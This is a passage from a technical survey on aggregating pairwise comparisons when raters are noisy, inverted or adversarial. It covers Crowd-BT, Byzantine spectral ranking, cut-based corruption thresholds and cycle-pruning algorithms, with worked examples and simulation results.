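ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) = ½ + (2η − 1)(p − ½).

This is the random-flip model with a separate flip rate, ε = 1 − η, for each rater. A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A rater with η = ½ is guessing and picks either item with probability ½ whatever the scores are, so their answers contribute only a constant factor to the likelihood. A rater with η = 0 reports i over j with probability 1 − p, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j, so this report carries the same information as an honest report of j over i.

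Differentiating the logarithm of this probability gives the pull that a report of i over j exerts on the gap between their scores:

(2η − 1)p(1 − p) / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)].

For η = 1 this is the ordinary residual, 1 − p, and for η = 0 it is −p, the same pull as a loss reported by an honest rater. For values in between, the most surprising reports lose most of their pull. If an item with a 1 per cent chance wins, the vote has a pull of 0.99 in the plain model but only 0.07 for a rater with η = 0.9, because the report is more likely to be a mistake than a real upset. Huber's loss only caps the influence of such a vote.

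Chen and colleagues start with every η set to 1, then alternate between fitting the scores with η fixed and fitting each rater's η with the scores fixed. They also add an imaginary item with one win and one loss against every real item, which keeps the scores finite even for an item that won all its comparisons.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, and raters X, Y and Z each judge 100 contests between them. X and Y answer honestly and each choose A 90 times. Z answers backwards and chooses A 10 times. The first fit pools the votes, 190 to 110, and estimates A's probability of winning as 0.633. This implies a score gap of 0.547, but the true gap is 2.197. At that estimated probability, a perfect rater would choose A 63 per cent of the time and a fully backwards one 37 per cent. X and Y chose A more than 63 per cent of the time and Z less than 37 per cent, so the best reliabilities are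 at the limits, 1 for X and Y and 0 for Z. The next fit reverses Z's answers, which makes the count 270 to 30 and recovers the true gap, and further rounds don't change the estimates.

Reliabilities of 0, 0 and 1 with p = 0.1 fit these data just as well. In general, the reporting probability ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) stays the same if every η is replaced with 1 − η and the ranking is reversed, so that every p becomes 1 − p. The data therefore fit two honest raters and one backwards rater as well as they fit one honest rater and two backwards raters. Starting at η = 1 favours the majority's ranking, because the first step is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

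A single pair leaves a further ambiguity, because p = 1 with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 also fits. Adding more items can resolve this ambiguity. If raters choose A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time, they should choose A over C 94 per cent of the time if they are perfectly reliable, but 88 per cent if η = 0.9.

Chen and colleagues tested the starting point in a simulation with 100 items, 400 random pairs and ten raters per pair. They drew the reliabilities of 100 raters from distributions with different means. The table gives the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

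| Mean reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

When most raters answered backwards, Crowd-BT with the usual starting values did worse than the plain model because it strengthened a false consensus. Its accuracy was 0.109, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Accuracy rose to 0.897, about the same as with mostly good raters, when each rater was given five gold pairs, whose right answers the analyst already knows, and η started at the share that rater answered correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that an analyst without experts could treat a pair as gold if more than ten raters judged it and at least 90 per cent agreed. This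 would not help here, since a backwards majority would make the gold answers wrong too.

The gain on real data was smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two passages was harder to read, and collected 12,728 judgements of 491 documents with known reading levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8 per cent of document pairs in the right order, against 68.2 per cent for the Bradley–Terry model. The raters were already good, and about half had an estimated reliability close to 1. Each rater could also give at most 40 judgements, which limited how precisely η could be estimated. If the fitted p is 0.7 on every pair, 40 answers from a perfect rater give η a standard error of about 0.18.

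An analyst who pays for each answer can also use the estimates to choose whom to ask next. In a simulation, a rule that selected only the most informative pairs improved the ranking quickly and then made it worse, because it kept sending pairs to bad raters it had never tested. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for learning about raters. On the reading data, their strategy reached 90 per cent of the best accuracy for 3 per cent of the labelling cost.

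### Adversarial top-K ranking

In *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) calculated how many comparisons an analyst needs to find the best K of n items when some raters answer backwards. A share η of the votes comes from faithful raters, who report i over j with probability p, and the rest come from inverted raters, who do so with probability 1 − p. The analyst sees only the pooled votes. The compared pairs form an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each pair of items is included independently with the same probability.

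As votes accumulate, the share Y of votes for i over j approaches ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). An analyst who knows η can recover p from

(Y − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1).

This correction also removes the distortion that random flips cause in an unbalanced design. But dividing by 2η − 1 magnifies the sampling noise, and offsetting a noise level 1/(2η − 1) times as high takes 1/(2η − 1)² times as many votes. Suh and colleagues show that the total required is of the order

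n log n / ((2η − 1)²Δ²), where Δ = (w_K − w_{K+1}) / w_max.

Here Δ is the gap in weight between the Kth and (K+1)th best items, relative to the largest weight. They prove that this many comparisons are enough and that no method can succeed with fewer, apart from a constant factor.

If the analyst has to estimate η from the same data, their method needs up to the order of

n log²n / ((2η − 1)⁴Δ⁴).

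It is not known whether any method can do better, and the difference may be large. If 75 per cent of votes are faithful, the requirement for a wholly faithful crowd is multiplied by 4 when η is known and by 16 in the bound for unknown η. At 60 per cent, the factors are 25 and 625.

Guesses require far fewer extra comparisons than inverted votes. If the unfaithful votes are coin tosses and η is known, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/η², so a crowd in which half the votes are guesses needs four times as many. If half the votes are inverted, they cancel the honest ones and no number of comparisons is enough. The analysis assumes that η is above one half. If it is below, reversing every answer restores that condition, but the analyst must first know that most votes are inverted, which is again the ambiguity between η and 1 − η.

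### Guessing, poor discrimination and bias

Later models differ mainly in how they assume raters fail. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater makes an informed judgement with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. The probability of reporting i over j is qp + (1 − q)/2. This is Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2, which never falls below one half, so the model can give backwards raters' answers no weight but cannot reverse them. This lower bound also removes the symmetry between a ranking and its reverse. If most raters answer backwards, however, the model could still produce their ranking and treat the honest raters as guessers.

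Their fitting algorithm, BBQ, weights each vote by the probability that it was informed,

qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2).

For a rater with q = 0.8, a vote for an item with a 90 per cent chance of winning counts as 0.88 of a vote, while a vote for its opponent counts as 0.44. BBQ then updates the scores and every q, and recalculates the weights. No round can make the fit worse, whereas the gradient methods often used for Crowd-BT do not guarantee this. At the time, Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation.

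Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the score gap by a competency β between −1 and 1, so that the chance of reporting i over j is σ(β(θᵢ − θⱼ)). At a score gap of 4, a rater with η = 0.9 reports the better item 89 per cent of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 does so 88 per cent of the time. At a gap of 8, the figures are 90 and 98 per cent. The η model therefore suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button however easy the question is, while the β model suits raters who have trouble seeing small differences.

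Their algorithm, BoRaEM, needs no gold pairs. With the scores fixed, it sets each rater's competency to

β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where d is the score of the item that the rater chose minus the score of the other, and κ is a positive number that depends on the current fit. A rater who tends to choose higher-scored items gets a positive β, a guesser gets one near zero, and a backwards rater gets a negative one. Shejole and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every local optimum of the problem solved in each round is nearly as good as the best one. For the algorithm as a whole they guarantee only that the likelihood rises until it reaches a stationary point. Changing the sign of every score and every β still leaves all the probabilities the same.

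Other faults depend on what the rater sees. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT (2019), in which raters sometimes respond to an irrelevant feature such as an item's position on the screen, and BARP (2024), in which each rater is biased for or against items from a particular group. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) addresses differences in reliability among language models used as judges.

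### Learning whom to trust, ignore or invert

The choice between a ranking and its reverse matters most when a machine acts on the result. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which simulated robots learn from experts who compare recordings of the robots' movements. Its method, TriTrust, trains a neural network to score the recordings and gives each expert a trust value between −1 and 1, which has the same role as β. If the sign is wrong, the robot learns to do the opposite of what the reliable experts want.

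Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons can determine the scores and trust values, except that a constant can be added to all scores, and the signs of all scores and trust values can be flipped together. This requires a chain of comparisons linking all the recordings, and a chain of experts in which each neighbouring pair has judged the same two recordings, whose scores must differ. More data of the same kind cannot fix the sign. TriTrust therefore relies on its starting point, where every score is zero and every expert is equally trusted, so the majority determines the direction of the first step. Later steps reinforce that direction by raising the trust of experts who agree with it.

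In simulations with three reliable experts and one backwards expert, this starting point led to the right direction in all 200 runs, compared with 36 per cent when the scores started at large random values. With one reliable expert and three backwards ones, it failed every time. Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 possible mixes of reliable, guessing and backwards experts in a group of ten. The method succeeded about 99 per cent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered backwards ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Guessers made little difference except when the numbers of reliable and backwards experts were close, so reliable experts need not be a majority of the whole group.

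TriTrust reverses an expert's answers only if the expert consistently answers backwards. When an expert answered backwards at random a quarter or half of the time, the expert's trust value ended near zero or slightly positive. Hosseini and colleagues also trained complete robot controllers, again with simulated experts. When one expert in four answered backwards, TriTrust did better than methods that look for bad comparisons one by one.

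### Maximum-score aggregation

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, drop the formula for p. They assume only that there is a true order and that every rater, on every pair, is more likely to choose the better item. One rater may be right 51 per cent of the time on a pair and another 99 per cent. Their estimator, MASTER, chooses the ranking that agrees with the most judgements. Putting a pair in the right order gives more agreements on average than putting it in the wrong order, so the true ranking maximizes the expected total.

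If N comparisons are spread roughly evenly across all pairs of n items, the number of pairs in the wrong order is at most of the order n³ log n / (Nq²), where q is the smallest difference, over all raters and pairs, between the chance of a right answer and the chance of a wrong one. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore goes to zero once N is much larger than n log n / q². Finding the best ranking exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Zhang and Chen start from a smooth approximation, then try every reordering of three neighbouring items until none increases the number of judgements the ranking agrees with. In more than 95 per cent of their simulations, the result agreed with at least as many judgements as the true ranking did, which is all their theory requires.

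With 100 items, 10,000 comparisons and randomly varying reliability, MASTER put 2.3 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.4 per cent for the Bradley–Terry model. When the data followed the Bradley–Terry model, MASTER's error was 6.5 per cent and the Bradley–Terry model's was 3.8 per cent.

MASTER loses accuracy in that case because it ignores the size of a majority when it links results through a common opponent. Suppose A and B have each been compared only with C, and each won most of those comparisons. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C agree with the same number of judgements, so MASTER cannot distinguish between them, even if A won far more often. Ignoring the size of a majority can also limit the effect of a few unusual results. In men's tennis from 2000 to 2018, the Bradley–Terry model ranks Andy Roddick fifth and Lleyton Hewitt eleventh, while MASTER ranks Hewitt fifth.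 Zhang and Chen attribute Roddick's Bradley–Terry ranking to his five wins in nine matches against Novak Djokovic, the top-ranked player.

A rater who answers backwards violates the assumption behind MASTER. If only a minority of the raters on each pair do this, the better item still gets more votes in expectation, but MASTER can't flip the backwards answers to make use of them.

### Byzantine raters and Rank Centrality

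A single reliability or competency value cannot describe a rater who lies selectively. Someone who answers 95 questions honestly and lies on the five that involve a client's product may get an η of about 0.95. When two items are evenly matched, each lie then has nine-tenths of the influence of a perfectly reliable vote.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, make no assumption about how bad raters behave. Of K raters, F are Byzantine, meaning that they know all the data and can collude. The other raters all follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same weights. The analyst draws raters at random and decides in advance who will judge which pairs, so the Byzantine raters cannot add extra votes. They can still affect almost every edge of the graph, so the analyst cannot assume that most edges are clean, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

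The attack targets Rank Centrality, which estimates weights from a random walk over the items. At item i, the walk picks each opponent j with probability 1/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of opponents of any item. It then moves to j with probability equal to j's share of the votes between the two, and otherwise stays at i. Each item's estimated weight is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. With unlimited honest votes, the chance of moving from i to j is proportional to wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). If the time spent at each item is proportional to its weight, the flows from i to j and from j to i are both proportional to wᵢwⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), so the walk is in balance and the estimates are correct.

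For honest votes on a random graph, the relative error is at most of the order √(log n / (kd)), where k is the number of votes on each pair and d the average number of opponents, so it vanishes as k grows. Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of raters always votes for the weaker item, then for some sets of weights the error stays above a constant multiple of F/K, however many votes the analyst collects. These raters don't need to know the graph or anyone else's votes.

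The constant in the proof is small, but the harm can be large. Suppose half the items have weight 2 and half have weight 1, so that honest raters prefer a strong item to a weak one two times in three. If 30 per cent of raters always choose the weak item, the strong one gets only 0.7 × ⅔, or 47 per cent, of the votes. Every weak item then beats every strong one, and collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking more certain. This reversal occurs when the Byzantine share exceeds one quarter.

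### Filtering raters by their summed answers

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious raters before it runs the random walk. Honest answers are random, so one answer reveals little about a rater, but the sum of many answers is more predictable. If an item should beat each of 100 opponents with probability 0.6, an honest rater who judges all 100 pairs will choose it about 60 times, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a rater who chooses it only 20 times looks suspicious.

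A clever adversary could keep the total at 60 by choosing the item against all of the first 50 opponents and only ten of the rest. The difference between the two halves would then be 40, whereas for an honest rater it should be near zero. The filter therefore checks every way of giving the answers plus and minus signs. For each item i it does the following:

1. It draws k raters and has each of them compare i with all of its d opponents.
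2. For each of the 2^d patterns of signs, it adds up every rater's signed answers and finds the median of the k sums.
3. It marks the raters whose sums lie more than 5δ from the median, where δ is of the order √(d log k).
4. If a pattern marks more raters than chance among honest ones could explain, it removes all the raters marked for that pattern.

The median works as a reference point because, if a clear majority of raters are honest, more than half of the sums lie close to the honest average. Byzantine raters can shift the median only within that range. Byzantine raters who stay near the median on every pattern pass the filter, but their answers can do only limited harm. The filter also relies on honest raters having the same scores, so a minority with different tastes could look like colluders.

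Let ŵ be the estimated weights, w the true ones, and b the ratio of the largest true weight to the smallest. Datar and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ 480 b^(5/2) max(d_max/k, √(log k / d_min)),

where d_min is the smallest number of opponents. The Byzantine share may be anything up to (1 − ε)/2 for a fixed ε above zero, provided that k is at least 18d_max/ε² and the graph is dense enough. The first term comes from the few marked raters whom the filter tolerates, and the second from raters who stay just inside the limit. More votes on each pair reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, the analyst has to compare each item with more opponents. The constants are so large that the bound says nothing about studies of ordinary size. Even with b = 1, it falls below 1 only if each item has about five million opponents.

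The number of sign patterns doubles with each additional opponent. In a sparse random graph, d grows only as log n, so the running time is polynomial, but it is at least of order n⁶ even under the mildest density condition. A faster variant divides each item's opponents into groups of about log₂n and filters each group separately. Each group has only about n patterns, and the whole algorithm runs in O(n²) time. Its error bound is weaker, because the second term becomes √(log log n / log n). This term falls slowly, from 0.56 for 200 items to 0.44 for a million.

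### Performance against four strategies

Datar and colleagues tested the faster variant on 200 simulated items with 100 votes on each pair. The table shows the results with 30 per cent Byzantine raters. Kendall's tau is 1 when the estimated order matches the true one, around 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. "Error" means the relative error in the weights.

| What Byzantine raters do | Tau, Rank Centrality | Tau, fast filter | Error, Rank Centrality | Error, fast filter |
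|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the weaker item | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| All follow one arbitrary order | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Reverse an honest random answer | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Act honestly or choose the weaker item, at random for each pair | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The strategy that hurt Rank Centrality most was also the easiest to filter out. Workers who all answered from the same arbitrary order were harder to detect, probably because such an order agrees with the true one on about half the pairs.

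These results come from a modified version of the algorithm in the theorem. With the original thresholds, the fast filter would not remove anyone unless there were more than 10²¹ items, so Datar and colleagues used a much lower limit for marking raters and removed marked raters once they made up a twentieth of the k raters drawn. The experiments support the idea of the filter, but the error bound does not apply to the modified version.

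They also used 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi, because few data sets have the same rater compare one item with all its opponents. When Byzantine raters who reversed the true order replaced 20 per cent of the raters, the slower filter had a tau of 0.51 and Rank Centrality had 0.38. When the Byzantine raters instead all followed the same arbitrary order, the filter had 0.65 and Rank Centrality had 0.69, so the filter gave no advantage. The comparison favoured Rank Centrality somewhat, since its ranking of the original data served as the truth.

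### Why no method works once half the raters are Byzantine

The filter tolerates any fixed Byzantine share below one half, and Datar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tolerate a share of one half or more for all weights. The argument uses two sets of weights. In the first, half the items have weight 1 and the other half have a larger weight b, and in the second, the two halves exchange weights. If half the raters vote by the first set and half by the second, no algorithm can identify the Byzantine half from the votes.

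These votes could have arisen either because the first set of weights is true and the second camp is Byzantine, or because the second set is true and the first camp is Byzantine. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, so any algorithm gives the same answers with the same probabilities. No answer can be close to both sets, because they differ by a fixed relative amount. The probability that the answer is close to the first set and the probability that it is close to the second therefore add up to at most one, so at least one of them is at most one half. The algorithm fails at least half the time when that set is the true one.

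If more than half the raters are Byzantine, those in excess of the number of honest raters can give the same useless answer to every question. Even if an analyst knew which raters these were and discarded their votes, equal numbers of honest and Byzantine raters would remain.

The Byzantine raters in this proof only have to vote as if the strong items were weak and the weak ones strong, which takes no special knowledge of the honest votes. A rater with η = 0 in Crowd-BT does the same, so the proof relies on the same symmetry between a ranking and its reverse. In Crowd-BT, a few gold pairs can break that symmetry, because a backwards rater gets them wrong too. But a Byzantine rater who recognizes a gold pair can answer it correctly and lie about the others, so gold pairs are a safeguard only if raters cannot tell them from ordinary questions.

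## How much corruption a comparison graph can tolerate

Byzantine raters control only a share of the votes on each pair, whereas the adversary that Agarwal and colleagues studied fully controls some edges of the comparison graph and leaves the rest alone. Each edge records the fraction of L comparisons that one item won against the other. As L grows, this fraction approaches the true win probability on uncorrupted edges, so sampling noise disappears and only the corruption remains. The graph's tolerance is then the number of edges an adversary can control before no method can recover the weights.

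### The single-cut attack

Their example has five items with weights (7, 14, 14, 14, 21)/70 and seven edges, three of which connect item 1 or 2 to one of the other items. The adversary doubles the weights of items 1 and 2 and multiplies the other three weights by 4/7, which gives (14, 28, 8, 8, 12)/70. It then changes the comparisons on the three connecting edges to match the new weights.

| Edge | First item's true win probability | After the attack |
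|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3–4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4–5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 1–3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1–4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2–4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |

All seven edges fit the new weights perfectly, so the data contain no trace of tampering. Item 1 rises from last place to second, and item 5 falls from first to third. The order within each group stays the same.

The attack raises the scores of items 1 and 2 by ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 relative to the others. It changes the fewest edges of any cycle-free corruption, the kind HodgeRank does not detect, because the adversary has to rewrite every edge between items whose scores shift by different amounts, and those edges always include a complete cut.

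### Honest majorities across every cut

An adversary who only wants to make the true weights unrecoverable needs to rewrite fewer edges. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons on each edge, the weights are identifiable if and only if honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut of the graph.

To see why a majority is necessary, suppose six edges cross a cut. Three match weights w, and the other three match the weights w′ that a single-cut attack would produce. Every edge within either side of the cut matches both. As with the one-half limit for Byzantine raters, the data then fit w with the second three edges corrupted as well as they fit w′ with the first three corrupted.

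A majority is enough because two different sets of weights, w and w′, cannot both agree with more than half of the edges across every cut. To prove this, we can group the items by the ratio wᵢ/w′ᵢ. Since w and w′ differ, there are at least two groups. Every edge that crosses the cut around one group joins items with different ratios, so w and w′ imply different odds for that edge, and it can agree with at most one of them.

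The necessity half of the result describes the worst case. If corrupted edges contradict one another, they support no single alternative, so the honest edges may still be distinguishable even when outnumbered.

### The one-quarter threshold

For a large random graph, a limit on the corruption at each item can replace the condition on cuts. Suppose each pair of n items has an edge with probability p, so each item has about np edges. At each item, the adversary may add, delete or rewrite edges, up to a fraction γ of the item's original number of edges.

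Take a group of s items, no more than half the total. About s(n − s)p edges leave the group. Each of them touches exactly one item in the group, so the adversary can rewrite at most γsnp of them. Honest edges keep their majority if this is less than half of the total, which means

γ < ½(1 − s/n).

The limit is close to half of each item's edges for a single item, 45 per cent for a tenth of the items, and one quarter for half the items. It is lowest for a balanced cut because only half of each item's edges cross the cut, and corrupting half of those produces a tie.

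An adversary who can corrupt slightly more than a quarter of each item's edges can always succeed. The adversary picks a random balanced cut and, for each item on one side, rewrites just over half of its crossing edges, chosen at random. The random choice spreads the corrupted edges evenly over the items on the other side, so none of them exceeds the limit.

In a complete graph, the counting argument does not depend on randomness. With 16 items, 64 edges cross a balanced cut. Rewriting four of the 15 edges at each item can corrupt 32 of those 64, producing a tie, while rewriting three leaves uncorrupted edges in the majority across every cut. In sparser random graphs, the threshold applies to very large samples. By the constants in the published proof, a guarantee for n items at 20 per cent corruption requires more than 4,800 ln n edges per item, which is possible only when n exceeds 50,000.

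The limit on each item is essential because without it, an adversary could move one item at will by rewriting half of its edges, which is only about 1/n of all edges. Rewriting an edge has twice the effect of adding or deleting one, since it both removes an honest edge and adds a false one. An adversary who can only add edges must add about half as many per item as the item already has to tie a balanced cut.

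Below the threshold, a proposed answer is easy to check because only the true weights agree with more than three quarters of the edges at every item. False weights can come close to that share, because a balanced cut attack leaves the edges inside each half intact and corrupts half of the crossing edges to match the false weights. Checking every cut directly would be infeasible, since even 50 items have about 560 trillion cuts.

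### Sparse cuts

Outside random graphs, limiting how many of each item's comparisons an adversary can corrupt may offer almost no protection. Suppose there are two groups of 100 items. Raters have compared every pair within each group, and each item with one item from the other group. Of the 10,000 edges, only 100 run between the groups. An adversary who rewrites 50 of these produces a tie between the groups, while changing only 0.5 per cent of all edges and at most one of each item's 100 comparisons.

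Some real data sets tolerate even less corruption. Agarwal and colleagues found that GIF and YouTube, two data sets from earlier ranking research, contain cuts where one corrupted edge is enough to destroy the honest majority, so they left both out of their experiments. More votes on the same pairs would not have helped, because the theorem's condition depends on the number of edges, not the number of votes on each edge. The remedy is to compare new pairs across those cuts. Standard algorithms can find the cut with the fewest edges, and an adversary who corrupts fewer than half that number of edges, anywhere in the graph, cannot hide the true weights.

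*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) sets a less strict goal than exact recovery. It measures robustness by the size of the smallest attack that changes a result by at least a chosen amount. Identifiability is the extreme case, in which any change counts. The paper proposes allowing ties, since attacks often target items that are close together. Ties protect against swaps between near equals, but an adversary can still shift a whole group of items by any amount if only a few comparisons connect it to the rest.

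### Pruning inconsistent cycles

The cut theorem doesn't show how to find the weights. To find them, Agarwal and colleagues look for inconsistent cycles, as HodgeRank does, but they multiply odds instead of adding leads. If every edge in a cycle is correct, the odds wᵤ/wᵥ around it multiply to 1 because the weights cancel, so any other product means at least one edge is false.

Suppose the adversary in the five-item example changes only the odds on edge 1–3, from 1/2 to 7/4. The product of the odds around triangle 1–3–4 is now 7/4 × 1 × 2 = 3.5 instead of 1. All four cycles through edge 1–3 are inconsistent, and it is the only edge common to all four.

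The algorithm gives each edge e a number x(e) between 0 and 1, where a higher number means stronger suspicion. It minimizes the sum of these numbers under two sets of constraints:

- In every inconsistent cycle of at most 4 + log n / log(np) edges, the numbers must add up to at least 1.
- At every item, they may add up to at most log(np)/(125 log n) times the item's number of edges.

After solving this linear program, the algorithm deletes every edge with x(e) ≥ log(np)/(5 log n). It then estimates the weights from the remaining edges with Accelerated Spectral Ranking, a random-walk method similar to Rank Centrality.

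If we ignore the limit at each item, the only optimal solution in the small example puts x = 1 on edge 1–3 and 0 elsewhere. If the adversary also rewrites edge 1–4, false edges outnumber honest ones across the cut. The edges common to all inconsistent cycles are then 1–2 and 2–4, both honest, and the optimal solution puts all the suspicion on them. If the adversary rewrites all three crossing edges, no inconsistent cycles remain and the algorithm deletes nothing.

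The proof that pruning works on random graphs has four steps:

1. Setting x = 1 on the corrupted edges and 0 on the honest ones satisfies all the constraints, so the program has a solution.
2. The threshold for deletion is 25 times the limit on an item's average x, so the algorithm deletes at most one in 25 of an item's edges.
3. The adversary and the algorithm together remove fewer than np/20 honest edges at any item. A random graph survives this well enough that honest paths of at most 3 + log n / log(np) edges still join every pair of items.
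4. If a corrupted edge survived, it would complete such a path into a short inconsistent cycle. Every edge in that cycle would have x below the threshold, so the sum would be less than 1, which the constraints forbid.

The threshold therefore depends on cycle length. Denser graphs have shorter cycles, so each inconsistent cycle leaves fewer edges under suspicion, and the algorithm can tolerate more corruption.

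### The guarantee and the gap to one quarter

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm works if the corrupted share of each item's edges is at most

log(np) / (125 log n).

Since np cannot exceed n, this bound is never more than 1/125, or 0.8 per cent. The one-quarter threshold is at least 31 times as large. The proof also requires an average of at least 320 edges per item. With 10,000 items and 320 edges each, the bound is 0.5 per cent, which allows one corrupted edge per item. If the number of edges per item grows only as log n, the tolerated share shrinks towards zero as log log n / log n.

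Within that limit, the estimated weights w satisfy

‖w − w*‖₁ ≤ c b² log b √(log n / L),

where w* are the true weights, b is the largest ratio between two of them and c is a constant. The error falls with L at the same rate as in uncorrupted data and, unlike the median's, leaves no remainder that depends on the corrupted share. More comparisons make every honest edge more exact, so any large falsification eventually shows up in a cycle, and small ones do little harm.

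This advantage depends on the adversary leaving most edges uncorrupted. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error of ordinary maximum likelihood when a group of like-minded raters includes some who belong in other groups. The misplaced raters may affect any pair, and the bound includes a term that is proportional to their share of the group and does not shrink with more votes.

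The finite-sample guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose 1,000 items are all compared with one another, and their weights differ by at most a factor of two. Every pair then needs about 2.5 million comparisons before the theorem guarantees that an edge whose win probability is wrong by 0.1 will be removed.

### Closing the gap with absolute deviations

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could recover the weights on every graph with honest majorities. When the honest edges are exact, a simple one can. Let yᵤᵥ be the observed log-odds on an edge, and choose the scores that minimize

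Σ |yᵤᵥ − (θᵤ − θᵥ)|, summed over all edges.

This is also a linear program. It applies the limit of the Huber loss from the video-quality studies, as λ goes to zero, to log-odds.

To see why it works, suppose each item u's score moves away from the truth by dᵤ. On an honest edge between u and v, the deviation rises from zero to |dᵤ − dᵥ|, and on a corrupted edge it falls by at most |dᵤ − dᵥ|. This amount is the length of the interval of thresholds t that separate dᵤ from dᵥ. Each threshold cuts the items into those with d above t and those with d below. If honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut, then adding over all thresholds shows that the total rise exceeds the total fall. The true scores are therefore the unique minimum.

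The same count also gives a bound when the honest log-odds are noisy. In a large random graph with corruption rate ¼ − ε, the average error in the scores, apart from a common shift, is at most about 1/(2ε) times the average noise in the honest log-odds. At 15 per cent corruption the bound is five times the average noise, though a few items can still have large errors. The low limit of 0.8 per cent therefore comes from the analysis of cycle pruning and does not reflect the difficulty of the problem.

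### Tests on synthetic, sushi and Irish data

Agarwal and colleagues tested cycle pruning far beyond its proven limit. They generated random graphs of 50 items, in which each item had about eight edges, and attacked a balanced cut, using false weights that gave half the items only 2 per cent of the total weight. They varied the corruption rate from 5 to 25 per cent and ran 50 trials at each level. The errors of maximum likelihood and of unfiltered spectral ranking grew steadily with the rate. With pruning, the error did not depend on the rate until corruption was heavy enough for some false edges to pass the filter.

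These tests must have used a looser limit on each item than the theorem does, because at this size the theorem's limit would leave the program with no solution. It allows an item with eight edges a total x of about 0.03, while every inconsistent cycle needs a total of 1 over at most five edges.

For real data, the researchers used full rankings of 16 kinds of sushi and of 12 options in an Irish data set, which let them calculate a result for every pair. They kept 30 per cent of the pairs at random, treated the spectral estimates from the original data as the truth, and added false edges between two random halves of the items. Pruning gave estimates close to those from clean data, while the other two methods produced large errors even at low corruption rates. The results were similar when the false edges were placed at random and followed an unrelated set of weights.

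The real-data attack was milder than its rates suggest, because it added edges without changing existing ones. With 16 items and a rate of 25 per cent, each item in the attacked half receives about one false edge, and genuine edges across the cut still outnumber false ones by about two to one. The evaluation also included no other robust method.

### Triangles, and corruption without coordination

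Computer-vision researchers face a similar problem when they work out the orientations of many cameras from measured rotations between pairs of cameras, because some of the measurements are badly wrong. In *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, Lerman and Shi (2019) estimate how corrupt each edge is from the inconsistency of the triangles that contain it. They repeat the estimate, gradually ignoring triangles whose other two edges look corrupt. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by 4λ, where λ is the largest share, across all edges, of an edge's triangles that contain another corrupted edge, so the method succeeds if λ is below one quarter.

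In a large complete graph, that condition holds if less than an eighth of each item's edges are corrupt, because corrupt edges at an edge's two endpoints can spoil at most twice that share of its triangles. This threshold would be about 15 times the one guaranteed for cycle pruning. But the proof requires distances with an upper limit, which rotations have but log-odds do not. The proof also fails in sparse graphs, where many edges belong to no triangle.

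*Robust Group Synchronization via Quadratic Programming* (Shi, Wyeth and Lerman, 2022) assumes that every edge belongs to at least one triangle whose other two edges are honest, and that every triangle with a corrupted edge is inconsistent. Independent random errors almost surely satisfy the second condition, and the method can then tolerate any corruption rate below 100 per cent if there are enough items. In a complete graph with 80 per cent of edges corrupt, about 1,900 items are enough. A cut attack violates the second condition because two edges rewritten to fit the same false weights form a consistent triangle with an honest edge inside one group.

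*Improved theoretical guarantee for rank aggregation via spectral method* (2023) likewise assumes that each observed score difference is either exact or uniform random noise. Tolerance figures from such models cannot be compared with the one-quarter threshold, which holds against coordinated corruption.

### Low-rank-plus-sparse recovery

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) looks for corruption in the matrix of log-odds, whose entry in row i and column j is θᵢ − θⱼ. This matrix has rank 2 because it equals θ1ᵀ − 1θᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Corruption adds a second matrix that is zero except at the false entries. An existing technique, robust principal component analysis, splits the sum into a low-rank part and a sparse part. The method then ranks the items by the number of opponents each beats in the repaired matrix.

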